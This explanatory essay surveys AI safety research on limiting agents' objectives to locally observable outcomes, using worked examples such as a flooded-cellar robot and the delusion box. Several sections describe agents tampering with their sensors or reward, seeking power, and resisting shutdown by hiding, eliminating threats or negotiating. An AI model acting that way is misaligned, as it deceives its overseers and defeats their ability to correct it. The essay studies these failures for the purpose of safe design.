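# Restricting an AI agent's objectives to locally observable outcomes

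## What it means for an objective to be local

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve an objective. Examples include a chess program and a language model that reads files, runs code and books flights for a user. One worry about very capable agents is that those with ambitious objectives may seek money, computing power and protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any large project. These would be instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help it achieve something else.

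The scope of this worry depends on the agent's objective. *AGI safety from first principles* limits it to agents whose final goals are "large-scale enough to benefit" from such instrumental goals, and which pursue them even to extreme outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision theory and finds some truth in the claim that they will, but concludes that the claim may predict little, because it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Both results suggest building an agent whose objective covers only what it can observe nearby or soon. If the agent is indifferent to everything else, it may have no reason to make far-reaching plans. Proposals of this kind define "nearby" in quite different ways.

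### The basic terms

An *observation* is the data an agent receives through its sensors at one moment. For a thermostat on a living-room wall, it is a single number, such as 20 °C. The *world state* is how things are at that moment, including what no sensor reports, such as a cold back bedroom, an open kitchen window, or a lamp left on under the thermostat. *Partial observability* is the condition in which different world states can produce the same observation. A reading of 20 °C, for example, can come from a warm house or from a freezing one with a lamp under the thermostat. Partial observability also affects a person upstairs who wants the house warm, since she learns about the open kitchen window only by going down to look. An agent's *history* is the sequence of its observations and actions so far, and it can help the agent tell such states apart. For example, a history in which the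 reading jumps four degrees while the boiler is off suggests a lamp.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose the householder assigns 1 to a night with the whole house warm, 0.5 to a night with half of it warm and 0 to a cold house. If her old boiler has an 80% chance of heating everything and otherwise fails completely, relying on it has an expected value of 0.8. Electric heaters that warm half the house with 95% reliability have an expected value of 0.475, so she relies on the boiler. *On Goal-Models* notes that people typically think of a utility function as accepting any state of the world, or any whole course of events. The mathematics doesn't require this breadth, so a designer can write a function that depends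 only on the thermostat's readings.

That choice separates the two kinds of objective that matter most here. An *objective over observations* is a function u(o₁, …, oₜ) that depends only on the observations o that the agent's sensors report. An *objective over world states* is a function u(s₁, …, sₜ) that depends on the actual states s of the world, whether or not the agent ever sees them. The householder's objective is over world states, because a cold bedroom counts against her plan even if she sleeps through it.

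Designers of learning systems often supply a *reward* instead of a utility function. The reward is a number that the system receives during training or operation, and a program usually computes it from observable data. A learning thermostat might earn one point for every minute in which its reading is between 19 and 21 °C. An *episode* is a bounded period over which the reward adds up before the count restarts. For the thermostat, it could run from midnight to midnight. The *horizon* is the time after which outcomes no longer count toward the agent's objective. Episode and horizon often coincide on paper, but they may differ in a trained system because the episode is part of the training setup, while the horizon depends on the objective the agent ends up with. Experiments are needed to check whether they match.

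### Shimi's definition

*Locality of goals* (Adam Shimi, 2020) proposes measuring a goal's locality by how far from the agent one would need to look to check whether the goal has been met. In a model of the world that contains the agent, locality is inversely proportional to the radius of the smallest ball around the agent that contains everything one would need to inspect. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is close to the most local goal possible. Keeping the room at 23 °C requires a ball the size of the room, and a goal of no deaths from cancer anywhere requires one the size of the inhabited world.

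How local a goal is depends on which outcomes count toward it, not on how much the agent understands. A thermostat with a complete model of the weather would still have a highly local goal if that goal depended only on its own temperature reading.

If the model of the world includes time, the ball also extends into the past and future. Shimi illustrates this with a series of robots. The first simply twitches, the second maximises its twitching over the next second, the third over the next two seconds, and so on up to a robot that maximises its twitching over the whole future. He distinguishes this kind of short-sightedness from having a short-term goal in the everyday sense. Wanting an ice cream is a short-term goal because it ends once the ice cream is gone. Wanting an ice cream within four hours of every moment, for ever, is a permanent goal, but he still counts it as short-sighted. This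 second example is hard to reconcile with his definition. Each moment's demand is easy to check, but checking all of them requires looking at the entire future, and an agent that adds them up has a reason to care about its ice-cream supply a century from now.

The idea grew out of two earlier ways of sorting goals, the first of which came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational believer reliably predicts its behaviour, and he accepted that a thermostat qualifies. But he doubted that its goal concerns heat, because the same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined giving the device an eye that recognises shivering occupants, an ear to hear their complaints, enough geography to infer cold from being in Winnipeg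 in December, and the ability to buy fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to move to any other job, until it is natural to describe it as having beliefs about heat in the particular room it is in. Dennett thought the difference between the simple thermostat and a person was very large, but only one of degree.

Shimi draws from this a contrast between a goal that concerns only a sensor's input and one that depends on the surroundings. Dennett's example fits this contrast only loosely, because his additions are mostly ways of perceiving and acting, which don't change the objective of an agent with an explicit utility function. If a thermostat gains a camera and a fuel account, its utility can still depend on a single number.

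The second source was a conversation with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, about classifying an agent's goals using a boundary drawn around the agent. Goals can be functions of the environment outside the boundary, the input that crosses inward, the output that crosses outward, or the agent's internal state. A later essay, *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, formalized the scheme and gave examples. A video-game player that values the sight of a high score has a goal about input, a robot that values only twitching has a goal about output, and a "meditation bot" that values only inner peace has a goal about its internal state. Most human goals concern the environment, and many goals mix the categories. According to the essay, the boundary is a convenience, since agents are made of the same stuff as everything around them. A sensor, for example, is also an object in the world that somebody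 can move, cover or warm with a lamp.

Shimi wanted a measure of locality because he thought both very local and very distant goals were dangerous. Very local goals encourage an agent to tamper with its sensors, improving what the sensors or the reward signal report without improving what they were meant to measure. Very distant goals encourage it to gather resources and destroy whatever the goal leaves out. Rohin Shah, then summarising research for the Alignment Newsletter, drew the same contrast in his comment on the essay. John Wentworth, another commenter, suggested a reason why distant goals have this effect. Only a summary of local conditions affects what happens far away, so goals about distant things will tend to depend on the same local facts, even when the goals themselves are very different. One can read money and energy as summaries of this kind.

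Nobody in the exchange offered a proof or an experiment, and Shimi called his definition "far from a formalization". The introduction to the essay's series, *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, describes the posts as not fully polished and as the ideas of their individual authors. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis to test against particular designs.

### Objections to a single number

The most detailed criticism came from Joe Collman, a member of the same research group, in the discussion under Shimi's essay. His first point was that the distance to an outcome depends on who is checking it. An engineer might confirm that a system has met its goal by reading a memory chip 30 centimetres away, while the system itself has to consult a data store 200 miles away. Only the second distance affects how the system will behave, so locality has to be measured by how the agent itself checks the goal,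 translated into the engineer's model of the world.

Even then, the distance depends on what happens. For "Keep this room above 23 degrees", it is small unless somebody moves the room to the other side of the continent or, in Collman's more extreme version, splits it into four pieces and sends each to a separate galaxy. In the worst case, the radius has no upper limit for almost any goal about the environment. Collman expected the scale to collapse into two values, close to zero for goals about the environment and close to one for goals about inputs, outputs and internal states. One can reply that nobody is going to move a house with an ordinary thermostat, so a measure based on likely outcomes would keep most of its meaning there. That reply is weaker for a very capable agent, which might move things itself.

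A goal that requires certainty has an infinite radius. A person who has eaten an ice cream, for example, cannot completely rule out an elaborate deception, however far they search. Collman proposed instead measuring how far the agent must look to know, with probability above a threshold p, that it has succeeded. A thermostat that needs 95% confidence can stop after checking two sensors. One that needs 99.9999% has reason to install more sensors, guard them and investigate everyone who comes near, although its goal still concerns a single room. On this account, the degree of certainty an agent seeks matters to safety as much as the distance does. The threshold introduces a complication, because a system that trusts its memory can check most goals at almost no distance by consulting a record inside itself.

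His last point about the measure is that a goal about one vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same locality as a goal about the entire galaxy, since both need a ball of the same radius around the agent. Shimi had suggested letting the ball sit anywhere and adding its radius to its distance from the agent, but for a vase 200 miles away that sum is still about 200 miles. Collman instead proposed covering all the relevant places with balls of some minimum size and adding up their radii. This distinguishes the vase from the galaxy, but it treats a vase across the galaxy like a vase on the table. A designer who wants to limit an agent's ambitions therefore has to specify both how far away a goal can lie and how large a region it can cover.

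### Three restrictions: sensor, region and time

Shimi's ball also combines properties that a designer would set separately, such as how far away the thing a system values is and whether the system values that thing or a report of it. The incentive to tamper comes from valuing a report, regardless of how far away the reported thing is. A thermostat that values the actual temperature of its room gains nothing from a lamp under its sensor, even though its goal extends only a few metres. Conversely, a system that values a satellite image showing no forest fires has an objective that one can check at the screen, even though the image covers a continent.

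A restriction *by sensor* makes the objective a function of observations alone. It doesn't limit how near or far away the system acts. The satellite system may have reason to put out fires thousands of miles away or to doctor the image, whichever is easier. A restriction *by region* makes the objective a function of world states inside some boundary, including parts that no sensor reports. If the objective is "Every room of this house is warm", for example, the cold back bedroom counts against it. This removes the direct gain from a false reading, but the designer now has to specify the region in a way that still works for Collman's moving room, and has to give an objective about the bedroom to a machine that can learn about the bedroom only through sensors.

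A restriction *by time* sets a horizon, and it can apply to an objective that covers any amount of space. For example, "every house in the country is warm for the next hour" covers a whole country but lasts only an hour. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues formally define a goal with two separate parts, a set of target states and a time within which the agent must reach them. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes an extreme case, an agent whose utility function is zero for everything after the present step, so that it takes whichever action gives the largest immediate gain.

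The essay gives reasons to doubt that any single restriction is enough. An agent that values only approval of its own actions has a very local objective, but if it values total approval over a long future, it has reason to avoid being switched off. According to the essay, an agent with a short horizon would still take over the world if it could do so fast enough.

### Limits on what an agent may do or know

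None of these restrictions limits the agent's reach. *Embedded Agency* (2019) opens with a man called Alexei playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. These limits don't determine what he is trying to achieve. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives a more extreme example, an agent that sees only a computer monitor and acts only through a keyboard and mouse, but values the number of paperclips in the entire universe.

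Much practical engineering restricts the channels through which an agent can act. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes current language-model agents as a learned core joined to engineered software that turns its text into tool calls, queries and running code. Developers can narrow that connection without changing whatever objective the core has. Circumstances can also limit harm. *lower stakes alignment scenario* imagines half a universe with no other people in it, where a power-seeking AI has nobody to kill. Both kinds of limit leave the AI's motive in place and stop working if the barrier fails. A restricted objective instead leaves the agent able to act at a distance and relies on it having no reason to.

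Limits on an agent's knowledge can hide which kind of objective it has. A thermostat that has not learned that a lamp can fool its sensor will run the boiler whether it values the reading or the warmth. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* argues that behaviour seldom reveals which kind of objective an agent has, and that rewarding good behaviour does not determine which kind training produces. A designer who has watched the thermostat heat a house all winter does not know what it will do once it learns that a lamp can fool its sensor.

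## How a restricted objective changes plans about things the agent cannot see

An agent that cares only about its sensor readings still has to predict those readings, which depend on things it cannot see. For example, an open kitchen window affects a thermostat's next reading, even if the thermostat's objective doesn't mention the window. An agent with a restricted objective therefore still reasons about hidden parts of the world, but they matter to it only through their effect on its readings.

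### Planning with hidden states

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought a method for planning under partial observability from operations research into AI. Its opening example is a robot that has a map of a large office building but unreliable wheels and sensors. The robot sometimes goes too far or fails to move, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. If it reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same.

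The robot instead keeps a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every possible world state. After each action, it works out where that action could have led from each state it might have been in. It then gives more weight to the results that fit its new observation. If b is the old belief state, a the action and o the observation, the new probability of a state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

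where the final division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate this with a row of four squares. The third from the west is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot starts on one of those three, with equal probability, and tries to move east. The move works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot west. If a wall at either end blocks it, the robot stays where it is. If it doesn't see the goal after one attempt, it assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to the first, second and fourth squares. After a second attempt to move east without seeing the goal, these become about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is fairly confident that it is at the east end even though all the squares it has seen look the same.

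If b(s) is the probability the agent assigns to being in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in that state, the expected reward for a is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). A plan for several steps is a tree, with an action at the root, a branch for each observation that might follow, and a further action on each branch. The agent picks the tree with the highest expected total reward. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that this method doesn't separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world, because most actions do both. For example, a robot that crashes at the end of a corridor also learns that it is in a dead end.

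Restricting the objective changes only the quantity that the agent averages. The agent still needs a belief state and updates it in the same way. If its objective is over observations, it uses its beliefs about hidden things to predict its sensor readings, and hidden things matter to it only because they can affect how good those readings are.

### An invented example: the flooded cellar

Suppose a household robot has a camera that shows only the hall. The cellar will flood this week with probability 0.4 unless the robot closes a valve today. Closing the valve carries a penalty of 1, and a flood carries a penalty of 10. If the cellar floods, water will appear in the hall on day 5 with probability 0.5, and nothing else can bring water into the hall. The robot's objective always includes the penalties for its own actions, so the versions below differ only in which floods they count.

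Suppose first that the robot has an objective over world states, so any flood counts, even one it can't see. Doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and closing the valve has a penalty of 1, so the robot closes the valve.

Now suppose the robot's objective covers only what it observes over the next three days. A flood carries a penalty of 10 only if water appears in the camera image within that time, which cannot happen. Closing the valve carries a penalty of 1 and doing nothing carries none, so the robot does nothing. It may understand the plumbing perfectly and assign the same 40% probability to a flood, but the flood would not change any observation its objective covers.

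With a seven-day horizon, the expected cost of doing nothing rises to 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, and the robot closes the valve. It does the same thing as the robot that cares about the cellar, but only to keep water from appearing in the picture. Whether it protects the cellar therefore depends on how likely a flood is to appear there. If that probability were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the expected cost of doing nothing would be only 0.8, and the robot would leave the valve open.

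The seven-day robot may even make an effort to learn about the cellar. Suppose an inspection would reveal whether a flood is coming. The robot could then close the valve only in the 40% of cases where it needs to, reducing its expected loss from 1 to 0.4. The inspection is therefore worth up to 0.6 to it, the same as for the robot with an objective over world states. So how much attention an agent gives a hidden place is poor evidence that it cares about the place itself.

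The two robots would no longer act alike if they could cover the camera for a penalty of 0.5. A black image shows no water, so the seven-day robot would prefer this to closing the valve, which has a penalty of 1. The cellar would still flood with probability 0.4. The robot with an objective over world states would therefore assign covering the camera a penalty of 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, which is worse than doing nothing. Covering the camera is a crude version of using a *delusion box*, an imagined device that lets an agent choose its own sensor readings.

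The three-day robot leaves the camera alone only because the water arrives late. If water could reach the hall on day 2, this robot would face the same choice as the seven-day robot and would also cover the camera.

A robot that needs its camera to get around would lose more than 0.5 by covering it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the general point that an agent has some reason not to corrupt observations it shares with its reward function, because it may need the information. That reason disappears if the reward function uses separate observations. Scoring the robot through a second camera fixed to the hall ceiling would therefore make tampering more attractive, unless the designer could also protect that camera.

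### An objective over observations that still protects the cellar

Whether an objective over observations makes an agent neglect what it can't see, as the example suggests, depends on how the objective scores those observations. A short derivation in the discussion of John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) shows that an objective over observations and actions can produce exactly the same behaviour as an objective over world states.

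Wentworth's essay is about people's values, which often concern things they will never observe. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though they have no prospect of finding out. In a later note on the essay, he imagines paying to have his name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. He would care whether his name was really there, even though someone could remove the plaque just before launch without his knowing. He calls such things *latent variables*, meaning quantities in an agent's model of the world that the agent does not observe directly.

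Shimi commented that his idea of locality might help with this problem, and the derivation came in reply. Let O be the agent's observations, A its actions and u(world) its utility function over world states. Then define a new utility function:

u′(O, A) = E[u(world) | O, A]

For any record of observations and actions, u′ is the average utility of the worlds that could have produced that record, weighted by their probabilities. The agent evaluates a plan by averaging u′ over the observations the plan might lead to. This gives every plan the same score as averaging u over the possible worlds, so the agent behaves the same way under both functions.

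In the cellar example, the calculation depends on how likely a flood is when the hall is dry. In 100 weeks without closing the valve, the robot should expect 40 floods, of which 20 would show in the hall. The hall would stay dry in the other 80 weeks, and the cellar would be flooded in 20 of them. If the robot does nothing and the hall stays dry, the probability of a flood is therefore 25%, and that record scores 0.25 × −10 = −2.5.

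| What the robot did | What it saw over seven days | Probability of a flood | Score if only visible water counts | Score under u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Water in the hall | 100% | −10 | −10 |
| Nothing | A dry hall | 25% | 0 | −2.5 |
| Closed the valve | A dry hall | 0% | −1 | −1 |
| Covered the camera | A black image | 40% | −0.5 | −4.5 |

Under u′, doing nothing has an expected score of 0.2 × −10 + 0.8 × −2.5 = −4. Closing the valve scores −1 and covering the camera scores −4.5. These scores are the negatives of the expected losses for the robot with an objective over world states. The robot again closes the valve and leaves the camera alone, because a black image no longer counts as a good outcome.

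Closing the valve is still the best plan if the record is shortened so that u′ takes only the first three days of observations. A robot that has done nothing will see a dry hall for those three days whether or not the cellar is flooding, so the probability of a flood remains 40% and the record scores −4.

Saying that an objective is "about observations", or about observations in the next three days, therefore doesn't by itself restrict anything. The earlier robots neglected the cellar because their objective scored a dry hall the same regardless of what it implied about the cellar. A designer who wants an agent to be indifferent to hidden things has to build that indifference into the scores, as well as limit the data that go into them.

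The result is also a problem for Shimi's measure of locality. Checking how well the robot has done under u′ requires only the camera images and a log of the robot's actions, both of which could be stored inside the robot. u′ would then count as extremely local, even though the robot goes out of its way to protect the cellar. Watching the robot wouldn't show whether its goal was u or u′, since it would act the same way under both.

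### Where the equivalence stops

The derivation requires a record of the agent's actions as well as its observations. Suppose the robot can hang a photograph of the dry hall in front of its camera for 0.5. The images are then identical to those it would see after closing the valve, so a function of the images alone must give both cases the same score. A function of the complete history can score them differently because the history records that the robot hung the photograph. The equivalence therefore doesn't hold for an objective defined strictly over observations, unless the sensors also report the agent's actions.

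It also holds only relative to one fixed model of the world, which supplies the probabilities in u′. Kaelbling and colleagues face a similar issue when they calculate rewards from belief states. They acknowledge that this looks strange, since the agent seems to be rewarded for "merely believing that it is in good states". But they argue that the agent's beliefs come from a correct model of its surroundings and sensors, so the reward it expects is the reward it will get on average. This is not guaranteed if the model is wrong.

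Suppose the designers calculate the scores in the table and install them permanently. The householder then fits a pump, which the designers' model didn't include, and the probability of a flood falls to 0.05. Once the robot learns this, a version that values the cellar directly will leave the valve open, because the expected loss from flooding is only 0.5. The robot with the installed table will still close the valve, because a dry hall with the valve open still scores −2.5, a penalty based on the flood risk before the pump was fitted. Doing nothing therefore has an expected score of about −2.7, compared with −1 for closing the valve.

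The table also has no row for water in the hall after the robot has closed the valve, because this was impossible in the original model. If the valve turns out to leak, u′ assigns no score to what the robot sees.

A wider model would solve part of this problem. A review published with *The Pointers Problem* suggests that a learning agent's fixed model is best understood as a *prior*, which assigns starting probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works. If one of those hypotheses includes the pump, u′ can account for it when the evidence arrives. But the utility function then has to make sense under every hypothesis. One hypothesis might describe groundwater and soil pressure, while another describes burst pipes, and the robot needs a way to identify which states count as a flooded cellar in each.

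The reviewer proposes starting with a rough model that contains the things the utility function refers to but leaves much of their behavior unspecified. Every more detailed hypothesis must come with a rule that matches its states to states in the rough model. This lets an agent care about variables it cannot observe without knowing the correct model in advance. The designer must still choose a rough model that will remain usable as the agent learns, and the reviewer does not settle what such an agent can reliably learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

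Some latent variables may not correspond to anything. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI with a better model of the world might find nothing in it that matches the person's concept, and so have no clear way to help.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, by the same reviewer, considers a related case in which no experiment could tell apart two states with different rewards. It proposes attaching rewards to states defined by their observable consequences. This would restrict an objective much less than scoring what the hall camera shows, because it would ignore only differences that could never affect any observation. The flooded cellar would still count, since water may reach the hall and anyone can open the cellar door.

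### Turner's argument against rewards for single observations

The equivalence result depends on scoring a whole history. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that designers may be unable to express what they want with a reward function that scores each observation separately, even if nobody tampers with the reward signal. His argument concerns a capable agent that plans far ahead and can see only part of the world.

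Turner supposes that the designers have a reward function that takes an image from the agent's camera and returns the rating a wise and moral person would give it after thinking for as long as they liked. This still doesn't help, because many world states produce the same image, and even a wise person couldn't tell from the image alone which one produced it. A completely black picture could come from almost any situation, and a picture of people dying could be real or a perfect fake.

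The designers could try to choose rewards for their effects on behaviour instead. In the cellar example, they could attach a huge penalty to black images, and the seven-day robot would then close the valve because covering the camera would earn less reward. But this penalty works because the designers thought of that way to cheat, not because it reflects how bad a black image is, and it fails once the robot can use the photograph. Closing the valve and using the photograph both produce a week of dry-hall images, but closing the valve subtracts 1 from the robot's total reward and using the photograph subtracts only 0.5. The photograph therefore scores 0.5 higher whatever reward the designers give to an image of a dry hall.

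Turner concludes that one cannot judge a reward function of this kind without examining the environment and the agent's options in it. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter gives the example of an agent that is meant to gather all the blue blocks in a room and is rewarded for seeing blue. This may work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but it works badly if the agent also has a brush and blue paint. In the comments, Turner made a stronger claim about rewards that are weighted sums of a camera's colour values. He said any such reward, except the one that is always zero, would lead to disaster if given to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power.

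The problem is less severe when the reward can depend on more than one observation. A function of the last few images can distinguish a hall that has been dry all week from one where water has just receded. Game-playing systems often combine the last four frames of an Atari game in this way, which may be enough to determine what happens next. Turner thought his argument still applied to a fixed number of recent observations unless that number was enormous. He expected richer observations to help, and noted that the problem disappears in a fully observable environment, at least under the assumptions of a theorem about finite worlds without randomness.

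Scoring the complete history goes much further. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* claims that if some fixed policy reliably performs a task, there is a reward function over histories that encourages the task without encouraging the agent to tamper with the reward function's inputs. A *policy* is a rule that selects an action for each history, and this reward function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that rule. The household robot, for example, could get a reward for each day the log shows that it closed the valve at the start and never touched the camera, and no reward for the photograph.

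The paper describes this solution as conceptually simple but perhaps impractical. The designers have to recognise good behaviour throughout the history, which may require them to know in advance how to do the task. This is easy for a valve but much harder for a task that people want an AI to do because they don't know how to do it themselves.

Human judges can score histories without writing out the correct policy. Turner says his argument doesn't apply to a training method in which people compare sequences of observations instead of single images. But a longer record can still leave out what matters. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and learns from the person's rankings. The person ranks worlds low if mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures don't show, so the AI may learn that the person wants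 mass killings to stay out of the news. A judge needs a way to infer what happened outside the record, just as u′ needs a model that connects a dry hall to the state of the cellar.

One commenter on Turner's essay suggested defining the reward on the agent's internal model of the world instead of on its observations. Before acting, the robot would compare the worlds it expects each option to produce, including the state of the cellar. Covering the camera would gain it nothing, because it would still predict a flood. This would give the robot an objective over world states, and the designers would have to find the part of the model that represents a flooded cellar. Turner doubted that they could do this precisely enough. He gave the example of an agent that tries to make as many diamonds as possible. Its concept of a diamond would have to match the human one even in the odd cases that a powerful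 search might find. The commenter agreed that existing methods were insufficient, but saw progress in making image classifiers harder to fool as a reason for optimism.

Turner later withdrew the essay's framing because he no longer thinks that a reward function specifies the goal of a system trained with it. The calculations for the cellar robot don't depend on that assumption, because the robot is defined as maximising the score it is given.

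## Agents that value only what their sensors report

The strictest way to restrict an objective by sensor is to make it depend only on the data the agent receives. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined as a model of a maximally intelligent learner. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation that includes a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses actions to maximise the total reward it expects up to a fixed horizon. AIXI is purely theoretical because no computer could run it.

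AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each n-bit program a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Each new observation rules out the programs that would have produced something else, and AIXI uses the remaining programs to predict the rewards that would follow each possible action.

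A reward that arrives as input suits this method because it means the same thing in every program. A designer who wanted AIXI to value warm rooms would have to define a warm room in each of infinitely many programs, most of which contain no rooms. The simple definition also lets theorists prove results. Ring and Orseau note in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that only incomputable agents can be certain to find the best strategy, which makes them useful for studying the limits of real agents.

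The convenience depends on a strong assumption about the reward. Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an accurate signal of what an agent should do already contains a lot of knowledge about the environment. An agent that can change the signal can also make it inaccurate. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

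### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized this worry in 2011. They split the environment into an inner environment, where the agent's work takes place, and a delusion box between the inner environment and the agent's sensors. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged. The agent doesn't initially know about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that one exists.

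They compare four agents that learn and plan in the same way but have different utility functions. The *reinforcement-learning agent*, of which AIXI is a special case, values the reward in its input. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it would earn without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would earn the full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

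P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

This threshold is about 67% if honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and about 91% if it earns 0.9. Raising the reward for honest work can delay the switch but doesn't prevent it, because exploration can make the agent almost certain that the box exists.

The *goal-seeking agent* receives a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose three forged observations would satisfy the goal, while the real work takes ten steps. The agent will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%. Caring mostly about the near future therefore doesn't protect against sensor tampering, and here it makes forgery more attractive because forgery is faster.

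The *prediction-seeking agent* values correct predictions of its next input, so it programs the box to produce something easy to predict, such as the same image forever. The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible by some future date. It learns nothing new from a sequence it wrote itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already has full knowledge of the environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

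They present these results as "statements" and "arguments", and Hibbard notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. Still, the result for the reinforcement-learning agent is hard to avoid, because its utility is the number that the box can set.

### Why such an agent may still defend itself

An agent that has set its own reward to 1 has nothing left to gain, but it may still cause harm to avoid losing that reward. The reinforcement-learning agent has to overwrite only its reward, so it can still see its surroundings and plan. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also have to replace their other observations, so they can no longer see their surroundings.

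Ring and Orseau next suppose that the agent's program is stored in the environment, where other things can change it. In the simplest case, the program either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report zero. An agent that uses the box well then receives the full reward exactly when its program is intact. It therefore has the same utility function as an agent whose only aim is to survive, and behaves identically. They prove this result only for the special case and for agents that already know their environment, but expect it to hold more widely.

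An agent with a highly local objective can still have reasons to make far-reaching plans. Even if it values only a single number at its own input, anything that could change its program threatens that number, including a person in another building with access to the power supply. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for their goal-seeking agent to reach a state where it can safely use the delusion box, which lets it alter its own inputs.

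How far ahead the agent looks for threats depends on its time horizon, because the equivalence with a survival agent assumes that both have the same horizon. If the agent counts reward only over the next minute, it has no reason to resist something that would shut it down in an hour. Limiting the objective to sensor data doesn't provide this protection, so a designer would also have to limit the objective in time.

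Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to serve as a general AI. But it would be an odd choice for a designer who wants an agent with limited ambitions. The agent's interest in every part of its environment makes it resist the box and gives it reason to investigate distant places. It also has reason to protect its program so that it can keep learning.

### Dewey's utility functions over histories

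In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) replaced the reward with a utility function over the agent's history of observations and actions. The agent predicts the histories its actions might produce and scores them with this function. Dewey also considered agents that are uncertain which utility function is correct and treat their history as evidence.

Dewey's design removes one reason for an agent to tamper with its reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent for good work. A reinforcement-learning agent judges plans by how much reward it will receive, so it rates taking control of the button highly. Dewey's agent scores the same plan with its current utility function. If that function gives no credit for button presses, the agent gains nothing by taking control. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on specifying goals for AI, describes the key difference as judging plans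 with the current utility function instead of predicting what the utility function will report later.

The agent may still have reason to fake its other observations. In the essay's hypothetical example, designers train a neural network to recognise successful bridge-building and use it to score what the agent sees. The agent could then play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers could add examples of this trick to the training data, labelled as failures, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the agent keeps learning while the network stays fixed.

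Scoring the complete history can remove this reason too, as the cellar example showed. But someone still has to write a function that draws the right conclusions from the history, and replacing the reward doesn't make that task easier.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions and point out that some of the agent's hypotheses predict only a finite part of the history. Some researchers interpret this as a chance that the agent will die. An agent that adds up rewards gets nothing after that point, but a utility function over histories must assign a value to a history that stops there. That value affects how the agent behaves towards its off switch. If every interrupted history scores zero and every complete one scores more, the agent has a reason to avoid interruption.

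### Hibbard's two-step remedy

Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world. He explains the idea with his dogs, which he can't see or hear as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares whether they are happy. Deceiving himself about them wouldn't help, because he wants the dogs themselves to be well.

His agent works in two steps. It first finds the model q that best explains its history h, by maximising the product of q's starting probability and the probability that q would produce h. It then works out what the unobserved parts of the world might be like under that model. If z is one possible history of these hidden states, the utility is

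u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where the sum covers every possible z. This is the same kind of average as u′ in the cellar example, except that the agent learns the model for itself.

Hibbard tests this in a tiny world of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. A fixed rule usually takes them through a cycle of seven combinations, but at each step s has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent can see s and v but not r. It earns 1 whenever it sets a switch to match r. It can also overwrite what it sees of s and v, which gives it a delusion box.

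During a training period, a different utility function makes the agent learn about its world. The agent finds that s and v repeat a seven-step sequence. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't keep track of a seven-step cycle on their own. The sequence also usually resumes at the right place after the agent has overwritten its view for a few steps. The simplest explanation includes a third, hidden variable, r. The designers have defined the goal in terms of "the environment variable that is not observed", which now refers to r in the agent's model.

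Hibbard shows that the agent will then not tamper with its observations. The value of r always equals the value of s one step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching s can match r every time. If the agent covers its view, it has to rely on the usual cycle, and after 70 steps there is only a 49% chance that no error has interrupted that cycle. Forged readings don't help, because the agent can tell from its record of its own actions that they are forged.

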